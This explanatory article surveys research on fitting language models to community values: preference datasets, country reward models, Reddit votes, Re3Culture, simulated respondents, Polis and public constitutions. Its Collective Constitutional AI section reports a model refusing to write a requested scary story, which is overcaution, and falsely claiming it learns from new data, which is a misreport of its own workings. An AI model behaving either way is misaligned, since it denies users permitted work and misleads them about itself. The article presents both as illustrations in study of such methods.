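The judge had clear instructions about what to prefer, so human inconsistency can't explain why training on ordinary candidates barely changed the model in most cases. The same judge chose and graded the answers, which would normally be a weakness but here isolates the effect of the candidates. Making a single model's word choice more random did not reliably help either, since it changes the phrasing more than the values. When someone wrote that they were procrastinating and wanted to chat, four ordinary samples from GPT-4o all began "Of course!" and asked much the same question. The deliberately varied set included one reply that defended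 slowing down and another that suggested five minutes of work first.

Asking for diversity raised the share of sets with a traditional reply from 15 to 60 per cent, and the share with a survival-oriented reply from 30 to 53 per cent. But the model still determines which values count as diverse. Its replies might suggest care homes, home help and her brother to the daughter, but leave out a neighbour or a religious congregation. The researchers acknowledge that they have shown the benefit only for the two axes of the map. In a small preliminary study, they let about 200 people per country write their own reply when none of the options suited them. This is slower but can add an option that no model proposed.

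### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues used the new sampling method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so a researcher can see whether 70 per cent support means mild agreement or a split among annotators. Annotators also explained their choice in 44 per cent of comparisons, which provides some of the information that the choice alone leaves out.

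The dataset has gaps where values are most contested. When the researchers generated the shared prompts, they excluded politics, physical health and mental health. Questions about a frail parent would therefore come mainly from annotators' own conversations, where only one person judges each reply. Annotators also needed some English to follow the instructions.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found little sign in this dataset that people simply reward flattery, a common worry about preference data. In the English part, the chosen reply was more agreeable than a rejected one in 16.5 per cent of comparisons, less agreeable in 15.7 per cent, and equally agreeable in the rest.

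It is less clear that training on these choices gives a model a country's values. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, object that both PRISM and Community Alignment mainly capture preferences about ordinary assistant replies. As an alternative, they had language models turn the survey answers of 2,000 people in 20 countries into about 500,000 invented requests, each with a preferred and a rejected reply. They then trained a small Llama model for one country at a time and compared its answers to dilemmas with that country's scores in GLOBE, a study of managers' cultural values. Training on the invented pairs cut the average error by 15.7 per cent (Japan) to 27.7 per cent (India). Training on Community Alignment helped moderately for India but not for Brazil.

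People in India judged the survey-trained model's replies more typical of their country than the Community Alignment model's in 62 per cent of comparisons. In Brazil the figure was 52 per cent, close to chance. The evaluators judged which replies were more typical, not which they preferred, so a convincing stereotype could also have won. No person chose between the invented replies, so the method inherits any flaws in the survey.

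Agarwal and colleagues also found that, after training, the models for different countries kept only about 18 per cent of the variation between the countries' real profiles. Training on only the preferred replies kept 30 per cent. Good data about disagreement is therefore not enough if the tuning method pushes every model towards the same answers.

### Reward models for particular countries

A steerable reward model scores replies from the viewpoint of a chosen group. Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, built them for Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada, using PRISM ratings. They started from an existing "global" reward model trained on broad preference data. First they discarded pairs on which the global model already agreed with the national raters. They then gave each remaining pair a weight:

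weight = min(1, e^((r_chosen − r_rejected)/β))

Here the scores come from the global model, and β sets how sharply the weight falls. With β at 1, a pair has a weight of 0.37 if the global model scores the rejected reply one point higher than the chosen one, and 0.05 if the gap is three points.

The reasoning is that small disagreements probably reflect real cultural differences, while large ones are more likely to be mistakes or extreme views. That may be right for carelessly labelled pairs. But if Mexican raters choose the reply about the brother and the global model strongly favours the reply about care homes, the raters' choice gets almost no weight because it differs so much from the majority view.

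The new method predicted held-out choices only slightly better than ordinary training on a country's ratings. Starting from one global model, ordinary training predicted 62.1 per cent of choices on average and the best version of the new method predicted 63.4 per cent, while guessing would score 50. With a larger and newer global model, the figures were 62.9 and 63.0 per cent. On pairs where the first global model and the national raters disagreed, the best version matched the raters' choices only 28.7 per cent of the time. Training only on disagreements, without weights, raised this to 63.0 per cent but cut accuracy on all pairs to 46.9 per cent.

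Oh and colleagues call the disagreeing pairs "true country-specific" preferences, but they warn that this is a "measurement convenience" and does not capture authentic cultural values, which would require ethnographic work. A rater can disagree with the global model out of haste or personal taste, and the pairs the method emphasised often differed in tone, style or depth of explanation. Chileans and Mexicans were also judging English text, and a country needed only just over 20 respondents to qualify. The resulting score therefore can't be taken as the Mexican view of care homes.

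Researchers can also start from a community's norms instead of its disagreements. *CRISP* (2026) trained two small reward models on pairs derived from cultural norms, and both judged behaviour in cultural situations better than much larger general-purpose reward models. General skill at scoring replies evidently doesn't include skill at judging behaviour in these situations. However, a reward model trained on norms depends on whoever wrote them down.

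### Votes in online communities

Votes on online forums record people's judgements without anyone recruiting raters. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) uses 75,000 comments from 2016 and 2017, taken from 15 communities on Reddit, a discussion site where users vote comments up or down. The communities cover games, science, questions and answers, advice, and politics. The task was to distinguish comments that scored in the top 5 per cent of their own community from comments below the 70th percentile, with half of the comments in each group.

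The table shows the probability that each method ranks a randomly chosen popular comment above a randomly chosen less popular one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Preferring the least toxic comment | 0.45 |
| GPT-5-mini, given only the comment | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o, given only the comment | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o, also given the community and the comment being answered | 0.62 |
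| Small language model (Gemma 3 4B) trained on the votes, with the same context | 0.71 |
| ModernBERT, a text classifier, trained on all communities together | 0.73 |
| ModernBERT, trained separately for each community | 0.74 |

With a plain prompt, the language models rejected more than 80 per cent of the comments that communities had voted up. Goyal and colleagues read 150 of GPT-4o's errors and found that it often marked down short jokes, swearing and references that only regulars would understand. It also overrated authoritative-sounding comments that expert forums had rejected. Giving it Schwartz's values as a framework made it less strict but hardly better at ranking. Newer models may do better. But the small trained models beat much larger prompted ones, so examples of a community's judgements add information.

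The study's scores only partly support its conclusion that what counts as valuable depends on the community. Training separately for each community improved the best classifier's score by just 0.01, which suggests that much of what earns votes is common to all 15 communities. A simpler classifier improved by 0.04.

A model can also match a community's usual manner without predicting how it will react to a particular article. *HANDLE WITH CARE* (Wen, Lim and Ma, 2026) had two Gemini models write comments on 2020 news about COVID-19 as members of 207 Reddit communities, and compared these with the top-voted real comments. Naming the community helped the models match its general mood, but did little to help them match its reactions to particular articles. When Gemini 3.1 Pro also reasoned about the community's values first, 22.5 per cent of its comments were sarcastic, almost exactly the real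 rate. Yet its tone matched a real comment on the same article only 31 per cent of the time, the same as when it was given no information about the community.

Votes are decent evidence of a community's norms, meaning what members expect from a contribution, but weak evidence of its values. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that early and visible comments collect more votes and that people follow the crowd. Votes also depend on the forum's purpose. In the personal finance community, a comment on how to pay for a care home would probably get more votes than one about asking a brother, because people go there to discuss money. A researcher would need to find the same preference across many threads and forums, after allowing for timing and topic, and check it against the reasons members give before treating the votes as evidence about duty to parents.

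## Choosing the people, the situations and the kind of evidence

Researchers who collect new evidence about a community's values can choose whom to ask, which situations to ask about and what to record, while those who use Reddit votes have to accept the forum's members, topics and voting habits. Yao and colleagues built the Re3Culture dataset to test how much these choices matter. They asked people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to express their values in several ways, and compared the results.

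### How the researchers collected the judgements

Local recruitment firms looked for people with a lasting connection to one of the four cultures. They considered nationality, ethnicity, residence, language, family background and the culture people said they identified with. They also tried to include a range of ages and genders, different regions of China, Japan and South Korea, and different ethnic groups in Singapore. Yao and colleagues report more than 700 participants. Their detailed counts list 924 people who completed questionnaires, but judging by the averages per person, only about 504 went on to the written cases.

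Participants first filled in Schwartz's 21-portrait questionnaire and a Hofstede questionnaire. They then chose a topic and wrote three to five principles that people in their culture are expected to follow. Next they picked a concrete question on that topic, ranked the relevant values, wrote a response guided by the ranking, and listed responses that would be inappropriate. They answered each question twice, first as they thought their community would expect and then as they personally saw it.

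For example, one person in Singapore answered a question about whether people should keep in the background and not seek the spotlight. Showing modesty in public came first in the ranking for the community but did not appear in the personal ranking, where rewarding competence came first.

The candidate questions came from chatbot conversations and existing research datasets. An automated filter kept only questions that language models answered in clearly different ways when role-playing different cultures. Participants then answered only the questions they had rated at least 4 out of 5 for importance, cultural distinctiveness and realism. This selection spares participants trivial questions, but it favours topics on which cultures seem likely to differ, so the dataset can't show how far apart the four cultures are on ordinary requests.

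Participants gave 6,402 pairs of answers to 4,219 questions, or about 1.5 pairs per question. One or two pairs can't show how a community divides over a particular case, which is a problem for a study whose target is the distribution of judgements in a community. Researchers have to pool different questions on the same topic.

### Differences inside a culture

Yao and colleagues compared two groups by averaging each group's centred Schwartz scores and measuring the gap on each of the ten values. The average gap was 0.354 between cultures and 0.306 between demographic groups within a culture, on answers that ran from 0 to 5. Two age groups or regions in one country can therefore differ almost as much as two countries.

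Some of the 0.306 is probably chance, because averages over few people are unreliable. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1 and two groups have the same true average, samples of 30 people would differ by about 0.21 on average. Samples of 186, the size of the Japanese and Korean ones, would differ by about 0.08. But chance is unlikely to explain everything, because random subsets with as little as a fifth of the participants resembled the full sample more closely than demographic groups did.

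The choice of cultures also affects the comparison. China, Japan and South Korea share a Confucian heritage, and most Singaporeans are of Chinese descent. If the study had included Finland or Nigeria, the gap between cultures would probably have been larger.

*Whence differences in value priorities?* (Fischer and Schwartz, 2011) supports the general point with three sets of data, the largest covering almost 85,000 people in 62 countries. It found more agreement than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. Only conformity values looked like good candidates for shared cultural meanings. In the care-home case, this suggests that a user's country may reveal more about the pressure she faces from relatives than about how much she cares for her mother.

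Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021), in *On “Nationology”*, defend nations as units of analysis. They argue that culture is by definition collective, so focusing on individual differences misses the point, and that averaging removes random variation between individuals, leaving the central tendency towards which a nation draws its members. This is a good defence of using national averages to describe nations, but not of using them to infer a particular user's views.

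The balance can also change over time. Greenfield (2013) argues that cities, communications technology and formal education have increased differences within countries while reducing differences between them, and doubts that Fischer and Schwartz would have found the same result decades earlier.

How much a country matters also depends on the questions. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* compares the survey answers of ten language models with those of 50,116 people in 30 countries. Each person received a score from 0 to 1 for how closely their answers matched a model's. Country alone explained between 7 and 28 per cent of the variation in these scores, depending on the model. Fifteen social characteristics, such as education, income and religion, together explained about as much or less. Country and these characteristics combined explained 28 to 43 per cent. Reweighting the countries to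 have a similar social make-up hardly reduced the differences between them, so a difference between Bulgaria and Sweden isn't simply due to education or income.

Country explained much less for most of the models, however, on Schwartz's 21 portraits. The researchers suggest that answers to the wider set of questions, which includes attitudes to same-sex couples, may partly reflect each country's politics and media. These results concern people's agreement with models, so they are only indirect evidence about values, but they fit the idea that countries differ more on concrete issues than on abstract values. A developer might reasonably use national data for opinions about care homes and still find nationality a poor guide to how much someone values tradition.

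### What people value and what they think others expect

When the same participants reported their own values and their community's, the two profiles were similar but not identical. In the written cases, the procedure encouraged participants to give different answers for themselves and their community. Reviewers flagged participants whose personal and community answers were very similar in more than 60 per cent of cases, and required changes above 80 per cent. The questionnaires had no such rule, so they are better evidence that people distinguish their own values from their community's.

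People can also be wrong about their community. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* reports that people in 55 countries underestimated the share of their compatriots willing to contribute money to fight climate change. The average gap was 28 percentage points, ranging from 11 in the United Kingdom to 43 in Bosnia and Herzegovina. Psychologists call this mistake pluralistic ignorance. It often has a conservative slant when it concerns attitudes towards other social groups, with people describing themselves as more open than they believe their society to be, according to research cited in *The Impact of Response Instruction and Target Group on the BIAS Map*.

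*The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* describes a danger for machines that follow recorded norms. Members of a community may uphold a norm that most of them privately dislike, because each assumes the others support it. Suppose most adult children in a town would accept a good care home for their parents but believe their neighbours would condemn it. A chatbot that relied on what people think others expect would repeat this mistake to each of them and help the norm persist. Asking people for their own views reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since those who fear disapproval may also hide their views from a researcher.

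Perceived expectations are still useful. A daughter whose relatives are likely to object to a care home may want to prepare for that conversation, whether or not their objection reflects what they would privately choose. It would make sense to base the advice itself on personal judgements and use perceived expectations to anticipate how others will react. This is only possible if the data record the two separately, and Yao and colleagues say existing collections do not.

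### Simulated respondents

Recruitment for Re3Culture cost between $15 and $28.50 per participant-hour. Having language models play members of a community could reduce this cost. Yao and colleagues tried this with general models such as GPT-5.6-sol and DeepSeek-v4-pro, models developed for particular Asian countries, and models they had fine-tuned on cultural data. Telling a model which culture or person to play brought its Schwartz profile closer to that of real participants, but the profiles of random subsets of real people were closer still.

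Simulated demographic groups also differed less from one another than real ones did. When models simulated a culture in general, their answers tended to match those of adults aged 18 to 44 better than those of older adults. In Singapore, they matched Chinese, Indian and Malay participants better than smaller groups such as Eurasians. The models' answers were also closer to what people thought their community expected than to what people themselves valued. A developer who used these simulations to set a default on elder care would therefore risk neglecting older people's views and repeating any mistakes people make about their community's expectations.

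*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) contains a more extreme example. On one World Values Survey question, GPT-4o and a version of the open model Tulu 3 fine-tuned on the survey each gave a single answer for all simulated respondents, even though real people's answers varied substantially. On another question, GPT-4o's answers varied slightly more than people's did, so a developer couldn't fix the problem by increasing the spread of all the simulated answers by the same amount. Comparing averages won't reliably reveal the problem because, as *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) points out, a model could match a group's average by giving everyone in it the views of a single typical member.

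The newest models are better, but they still need real data. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) measures a simulation's accuracy by how many real members of a group a survey would need to be equally accurate. The simplest alternative, assuming that every group thinks like the population as a whole, was as accurate as surveying 15 members, on average across twenty groups. Eleven GPT and Claude models, given no survey results, were as accurate as surveying between 6 and 27.

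The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, went from 27 to 163 when the prompt included the real result for the whole population. A model's errors for a group and for the population tend to be in the same direction, so correcting one largely corrects the other. Simulation is therefore a promising way to get more detail out of a real survey, but much less promising for a community that nobody has surveyed.

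### From general values to particular cases

Suppose a daughter's questionnaire puts tradition above self-direction. If general values settle particular cases, tradition should also rank above self-direction when she considers the care home. Yao and colleagues tested this by having GPT-5.4 assign each value their participants ranked to one of Schwartz's ten. A person's questionnaire predicted the order correctly about 53 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. Questionnaires from participants with less similar values did worse, so a person's own profile does contain some information about how they rank values in particular cases.

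The result doesn't show that general values hardly matter. Participants chose about three values per case, but the scoring distinguished only the first from the rest. A value such as "maintaining social harmony and stability" could also count as either conformity or security, and misclassifying values would push the score towards 50 per cent.

The test also compares values within a single case, where the facts may determine the order. For example, almost everyone might put a frail mother's safety first, whatever their general priorities. It would be more informative to check whether people who value tradition highly rank it higher than others do in the same case, but Re3Culture has too few answers per question for that. Still, the 53 per cent figure is a good reason not to derive advice on particular cases directly from a questionnaire.

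Priorities also changed with the topic. Yao and colleagues calculated each value's share of the total weight in participants' rankings. Conformity had a larger share than self-direction on law, rights and social justice (0.201 against 0.153), but a smaller one on personal life choices (0.115 against 0.361). The same daughter might put duty first when asked about a care home and independence first when asked about a job abroad, even though both decisions affect her mother.

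Some of this reversal between topics may be due to the lists from which participants chose values. Each question had its own list of up to 12 values, drawn from the answers of language models playing people from 22 cultures. Participants could add their own values, but a list for a legal question would naturally include more values about rules than a list for a career question.

The four communities mostly considered the same areas of life revealing. Family, education, work and personal life choices were among the most popular topics in all four. Singaporeans chose religion about 2 percentage points more often than the four-country average, and Chinese participants chose family about 1 point more often. The communities differed more clearly in the specific subjects they picked within a topic. A developer could therefore use one broad list of topics for all four countries, but would need local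 people to choose the cases.

### What an explicit ranking adds

Yao and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to classify the PRISM comments from 775 conversations. Only 11.4 per cent of the comments mentioned agreement with values, compared with 55.7 per cent for helpfulness and 29.5 per cent for factuality. People didn't mention values steadily more often as the values in the replies diverged. They did so in 5.7 per cent of comments for the quarter of comparisons with the most similar replies, 15.5 and 13.9 per cent for the middle quarters, and 10.4 per cent for the quarter with the most different replies.

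However, a daughter might call a reply helpful because it takes her duty to her mother seriously, without mentioning that reason. The classifier counted only stated reasons, so 11.4 per cent is better read as a minimum for the influence of values.

People can also give the same written answer for different reasons. Two people in Singapore considered whether neighbours should press residents to set their air conditioning to 25°C during a heatwave, and both said that it should remain a personal choice. One ranked educating people with facts first and using resources wisely second, while the other ranked people's freedom to choose first. If the power supply were about to fail, the first person might well accept some pressure and the second might not. Yao and colleagues offer such pairs as illustrations, so the pairs don't establish how often people agree for different reasons.

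Explicit rankings could solve this problem if they explain people's answers. To test whether they do, the researchers asked a language model whether each answer fitted the writer's ranking, then repeated the test with the top two values swapped.

| Judgement of the response | Original ranking (%) | Top two values swapped (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly follows the order of the values | 34.9 | 12.5 |
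| Fits the values, but the order is unclear | 60.4 | 72.0 |
| Conflicts with the ranking | 4.7 | 15.5 |

In the main result, 95.3 per cent of responses (the sum of the first two rows) fitted the original ranking. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same person wrote both parts under instructions to make them match, and human reviewers sent back responses that seemed to be driven by a lower-ranked value. The total was still 84.5 per cent after the swap, so most of the agreement doesn't depend on the order of the top two values.

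The fall from 34.9 to 12.5 per cent is better evidence. It suggests that in about a third of cases the order reflects something a reader could recognise in the response. But the test shows only that people can write an answer to suit a ranking, not that the ranking led them to their judgement or would predict their answer to a new case. A stronger test would collect the ranking and the response on different days, or use rankings from old cases to predict answers to new ones.

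Yao and colleagues provide some evidence about how far rankings carry over. Rankings were most alike among people of the same culture answering questions on the same topic. They differed more between cultures on the same topic, and still more between topics, even within a culture. The separate lists of values probably contribute to the difference between topics. Still, a developer who wanted to reuse rankings about elder care would do better to apply them to other questions about family than to unrelated questions from the same country.

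### Drawing the boundary of a community

The rules for joining a study can make a community look more uniform than it is. Re3Culture admitted people only if their nationality, language, family background and other characteristics consistently indicated that they belonged to the culture. This probably excluded some people with mixed backgrounds, who may have thought most about how two traditions differ. Participants also needed some familiarity with language models, which may have excluded many of the elderly parents most affected by questions about care. When participants described their community's principles, reviewers rejected views held by only a very small minority. This guards against careless answers, but it also lets outside reviewers help decide what counts as part of the culture.

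A developer who defines groups more narrowly reduces the risk of mixing people who disagree, but increases the risk of relying on too few people. For example, about 134 people in China wrote answers to cases. Dividing them by five regions and two genders would leave around 13 per group before taking age into account, and answers from 13 people would be a weak basis for a default.

Statistical tests can help with this decision. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) uses cultural consensus theory to separate countries with a single culture from those with several. The method examines patterns of agreement to judge whether people share one set of answers. It needs answers from real people, because simulated respondents could show a consensus that doesn't exist. On economic values, and on science and technology, language models agreed with one another more than people did, yet matched people's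 answers poorly.

Researchers can also regroup answers by age for one topic and by region for another if a dataset keeps each person's answers and background, as Yao and colleagues did, instead of only a national average. For elder care, the country still determines much of what a chatbot should mention, such as which services exist and who pays for them. But because values differ within a country, the chatbot may also need to present more than one reasonable arrangement.

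Yao and colleagues suggest treating information about a community as a starting estimate that should never override the values a user expresses. If a woman in Singapore writes that her brothers expect her to give up work to look after their mother, and that she doesn't want to, her message is better evidence of her values than her nationality or ethnic group.

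## Turning public deliberation into rules for a model

Users can correct a poor default by explaining their situation, but a developer still has to choose a default for users who don't. Most of the evidence discussed so far comes from people who answered questions alone. Deliberation lets people hear reasons and other views before they state or revise a judgement. It often produces a written text, which a developer can use as a model's constitution.

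### The case for hearing reasons first

Suppose 40 people in a Croatian town meet to decide what a chatbot should tell adult children about care homes. One man opposes homes because of an old news report about mistreatment, and a nurse tells him how inspections work now. A woman who privately sees nothing wrong with homes learns that half the room agrees with her. A questionnaire would have recorded the man's outdated fear as though it were a value, and left the woman believing that her neighbours would condemn her.

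The meeting's participants also have to agree on how to word the rule. They might write that a chatbot should ask what the parent wants before discussing who will provide the care. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the public write and revise the rules for national AI models. People could then read, cite and dispute those rules.

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) found that participants' views changed substantially on some questions after a public forum on chatbots that it ran with Meta. In a later forum, 503 people in the United States and India considered questions about AI agents. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026), participants in both countries preferred culturally tailored agents to standardised ones. But they wanted users to choose the tailoring themselves rather than have the agent infer it from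 their location or language, which is another objection to a single Croatian default.

A change of opinion doesn't prove that the new opinion is better or that discussion caused it. Participants may also have learned from briefing materials or thought longer about the question. Critics of deliberation also argue that people with more status tend to dominate the discussion. In the Croatian meeting, a daughter might keep quiet because her older brother is in the room, although she would have answered an anonymous survey honestly.

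### Whether voting on statements is deliberation

Meetings are expensive and hard to run with thousands of people. Polis, an open-source website, replaces discussion with voting on short statements that the participants write. As Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) explain in *Polis*, each participant sees one statement at a time and chooses "agree", "disagree" or "pass", which the software records as 1, −1 or 0. The votes form a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Where someone hasn't voted on a statement, the software fills the gap with the average vote.

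Principal component analysis, the method behind the Inglehart–Welzel map, then places each person on a two-dimensional map. A clustering program uses these positions to divide people into two to five groups that voted similarly. The software then ranks the statements by group-aware consensus, a score that is high only if every group tends to agree with the statement.

In 2015, civic technologists in Taiwan used Polis to consult the public on regulating Uber. Nearly 2,000 people took part and split into supporters and opponents of the company, but both groups wanted fair regulation and liability insurance. Agreement depended partly on wording. Uber's opponents rejected the statement that taxi drivers had bad manners, but accepted that taxi services could improve. Similarly, the residents of a town would probably agree that parents deserve good care, even if they disagreed about whether children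 should provide it.

Polis doesn't let people reply to one another. Small and colleagues left out discussion threads partly because threads let individuals take a conversation off topic. Connor (2026), in *Computing consensus*, objects that this changes the meaning of consensus from something people achieve by talking to a pattern that software finds in their votes. Connor quotes the leader of a Dutch civic association that gave up Polis after one trial. He could see no substantive connection between the statements Polis presented as the group's consensus. *Criticisms of the Methodology*, published by the makers of Polis at The Computational Democracy Project, accepts that it is reasonable to ask whether the tool surveys a population or develops consensus.

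Polis voting is only partly deliberation. Participants see other people's views, but a 140-character limit leaves little room for reasons, and nobody has to answer objections. The process resembles a survey in which the respondents write the questions, which improves on a fixed questionnaire because participants can raise points the researchers missed. But a high consensus score means only that people separately endorsed the same statement. Some might withdraw their support after hearing how the principle would disadvantage someone else.

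In Taiwan, face-to-face talks followed the voting. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a similar process at a December 2024 workshop on AI regulation, where the organisers used Polis results to choose statements for live discussion. The discussion changed some opinions more than others. Only 30 per cent of participants changed their view on whether the market should deal with AI's effects on industry.

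### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used Polis without the live discussion. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe training what they believe was the first language model fine-tuned on principles from the public. The experiment is still useful because it isolated the effect of the public's text, although its models are long out of date and Anthropic and OpenAI have since consulted the public again.

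A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and geography. The researchers admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had attracted poor submissions. The sample therefore represented Americans already paying attention to AI.

The researchers supplied the first 21 statements. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 votes each.

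The researchers then removed duplicates and nonsensical, offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275. They also rejected requests that a constitution could not fulfil, such as having the AI report illegal activity. This was sensible, but it meant participants could influence only what the chatbot would say.

The researchers then ranked the statements by group-aware consensus and kept the highest-ranked ones until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number they had counted in Anthropic's existing constitution. Matching the length made the comparison fairer and reduced the risk that training would fail. But the cut-off did not depend on how much the public agreed on, and a different one would have produced a different constitution.

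The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for comparing two replies. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The finished text had 75 principles.

A model first revised its own draft replies to fit the principles and trained on the revisions. Then a model applying the principles, instead of human raters, chose between pairs of replies. The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping the data, the settings and even the random seed the same. Differences between the two models should therefore come from the constitutions.

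### Disagreements that the constitution left out

About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's text put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. It also described good behaviour more often than it prohibited bad behaviour.

Anthropic's constitution had four principles about not offending people from non-Western or less industrialised backgrounds. The public's constitution had none, even though the researchers' starting statements included one in favour of respecting non-Western perspectives. Huang and colleagues warn that an American sample cannot represent other publics. The missing principles are an example of this risk, because a company could sell a model trained on the public constitution in countries that had no vote on it.

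Two of the other starting statements concerned the conflict behind many arguments about care homes. One put the common good above individual rights, and the other put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither entered the constitution, because the opinion groups disagreed about them. Huang and colleagues correctly describe the votes across all the statements as showing low polarisation and high consensus, but a constitution that contains only what every group accepts gives a model no guidance on the questions that divide the groups. The model must then rely on what it learned elsewhere, which on current evidence is likely to favour personal autonomy.

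Beltoft and colleagues propose keeping such disagreements in the text. A deliberating body would mark each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. An underdetermined provision is one the body deliberately leaves open. For a contested provision, the body would write a main version and one or more minority versions of equal standing, and record who supported each. The disagreement must persist after informed discussion, come from a recognisable group and concern values rather than facts, since evidence could settle a factual dispute.

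A constitution could then record that one group wants a chatbot to start with what the family can do, while another wants it to start with the parent's choices. The model might present both approaches, or use the main version unless a local service selects the other. Beltoft and colleagues have tested the process only in a simulation. The constitution remained stable when half of the simulated citizens acted in bad faith, as long as three quarters of the committee acted in good faith. This is some evidence that the process can resist sabotage, but finding a committee that meets this condition may be the hardest part.

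### What changed in the model

The two models performed about equally well on standard tests. The Elo scores in the last two rows of the table summarise how often human raters preferred a model's replies. Claude Instant 1.2, an Anthropic model of the time, has a score of zero.

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding (MMLU), % correct | 72.3 | 72.4 |
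| School mathematics (GSM8K), % correct | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| Helpfulness, Elo score | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, Elo score | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The 22-point difference in harmlessness was only just statistically significant. A difference of that size means raters would choose the model with Anthropic's constitution about 53 per cent of the time.

The public model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of BBQ, a test that uses questions the given facts don't answer to check whether a model falls back on stereotypes. The drop was especially large for disability. The public's principles on accessibility and equal treatment may explain the improvement. But a model that has learned to avoid taking sides might also do well by declining to guess, so the result doesn't necessarily mean the public model treats people more fairly in ordinary conversations.

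Public input also made the model's answers less like the public's opinions. On questions from American opinion surveys, its answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the model declining more often to give an opinion. Participants arguably asked for this when they voted for impartiality. People may want an AI to behave differently from themselves, so a close match with survey answers isn't a good test of whether a model follows a community's rules.

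Some replies show how a model can misapply a short principle. One public principle was "Choose the response that is least scary". When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the public model refused and the other model wrote one. The participants who supported the principle may only have wanted an AI that didn't frighten people. Another principle favoured responses that showed learning and improvement. Asked whether it could learn new things, the public model replied "Absolutely!" and said that more data made it smarter, while the other model correctly said that it did not learn from new experiences. The researchers wrote these prompts to bring out differences, so the examples don't show how often such replies occurred.

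The answer about learning also fits poorly with the public's principles on truthfulness. The constitution did not rank its principles, so the model had to resolve any conflict between them. The researchers also had no direct measure of whether the model followed each principle. They could show that changing the constitution changed the model, and that some of the changes matched the text. Their suggested improvements for future work include having participants discuss with each other and asking people to judge particular cases.

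### From public aims to expert rules

Another of the 75 principles, "Choose the response that has the most good qualities", leaves the model to decide what is good. *Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024) argues that such vagueness takes the power to set norms away from the public. But asking the public for precise rules requires people to predict what each rule will do, and they can get this wrong. Two people who both want a user in a health crisis to survive may prefer different replies because one of them is wrong about which reply would help.

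Chain of Alignment therefore has members of the public choose the objectives and experts write the rules that they expect to achieve them. Konya and colleagues tried this on three kinds of mental-health request, ranging from general information to high-risk situations.

About 300 Americans gave their views in an online group dialogue. GPT-4 drafted objectives from statements that had support across different groups, and seven mental-health experts revised the drafts in a two-hour workshop. About 300 members of the public then voted on the objectives. Each objective needed more than 75 per cent support overall and more than 66 per cent in the least supportive group. The final sets had 96 to 98 per cent support overall and at least 92 per cent in every group examined, including those defined by religion and political party.

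The experts then produced between 9 and 27 rules for each kind of request. To weight a rule, the researchers took the share of experts who thought it would help achieve an objective, subtracted the share who thought it would do harm, and averaged the result across objectives. The average weight was 0.35, where 1 would mean that every expert expected the rule to help with every objective. GPT-4o then graded how well a reply followed each rule, from −1 to 1, and a formula combined the grades:

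score = sum of (grade × weight) / sum of weights

For example, if a reply fully follows a rule with a weight of 0.6 and breaks one with a weight of 0.2, its score is (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.8, or 0.5. A developer could use this score as a reward in training.

To check the automatic scores, experts rated 65 replies directly against the public's objectives. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with the scores. Given one reply that the experts considered aligned and one they didn't, the score would rank the aligned reply higher about 96 per cent of the time. This is encouraging, but the sample was small, and the check relied on experts' opinions of the replies rather than outcomes for users. Konya and colleagues did not train a model on the scores, so nobody knows whether doing so would produce better advice or replies that merely score well.

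The method works best when people share an aim and disagree about how to achieve it. Nearly everyone wants a frail mother to be safe, and social workers know more than the public about preventing falls. But experts can't check whether her daughter should give up a job to care for her, as they could check a prediction. If the public's objectives include both the mother's wish to stay at home and the daughter's independence, the experts who write the rules will have to choose between them. Konya and colleagues designed the process to find objectives that people share, and leave conflicting aims to future work.

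### Constitutions for smaller communities

After its work with Anthropic, the Collective Intelligence Project built Community Models, a set of tools that lets any group write a constitution through Polis. The software uses an existing model, so the group doesn't need to train one. Each time a user asks a question, the model compares the question with the constitution, drafts a reply, checks the draft against the principles and revises it.

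Three of the groups that tried it had different concerns. Sri Lankan journalists who cover technology policy wanted a model fluent in Sinhala, Tamil and English that could explain technical ideas with local examples. Digital influencers in Nigeria asked for respect for the country's varied cultural and religious norms, and for community-led solutions before outside interventions. Second Life Project, a community for people returning from long prison sentences, wanted a chatbot that always recommended consulting a lawyer before contact with a parole officer.

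The last principle depends on knowledge that a developer might not have. Therapists who work for parole departments can pass on what a client tells them, so the standard advice to talk to a professional can put a former prisoner at risk. The principle is also more useful to a model than "be respectful" because it specifies what to do in a recognisable situation.

People tended to start with abstract values and found it much harder to specify what those values required of an AI, or where existing models fell short. The organisers now suggest starting with particular failures. For example, carers could bring in chatbot replies that misjudged their families and explain what was wrong with each.

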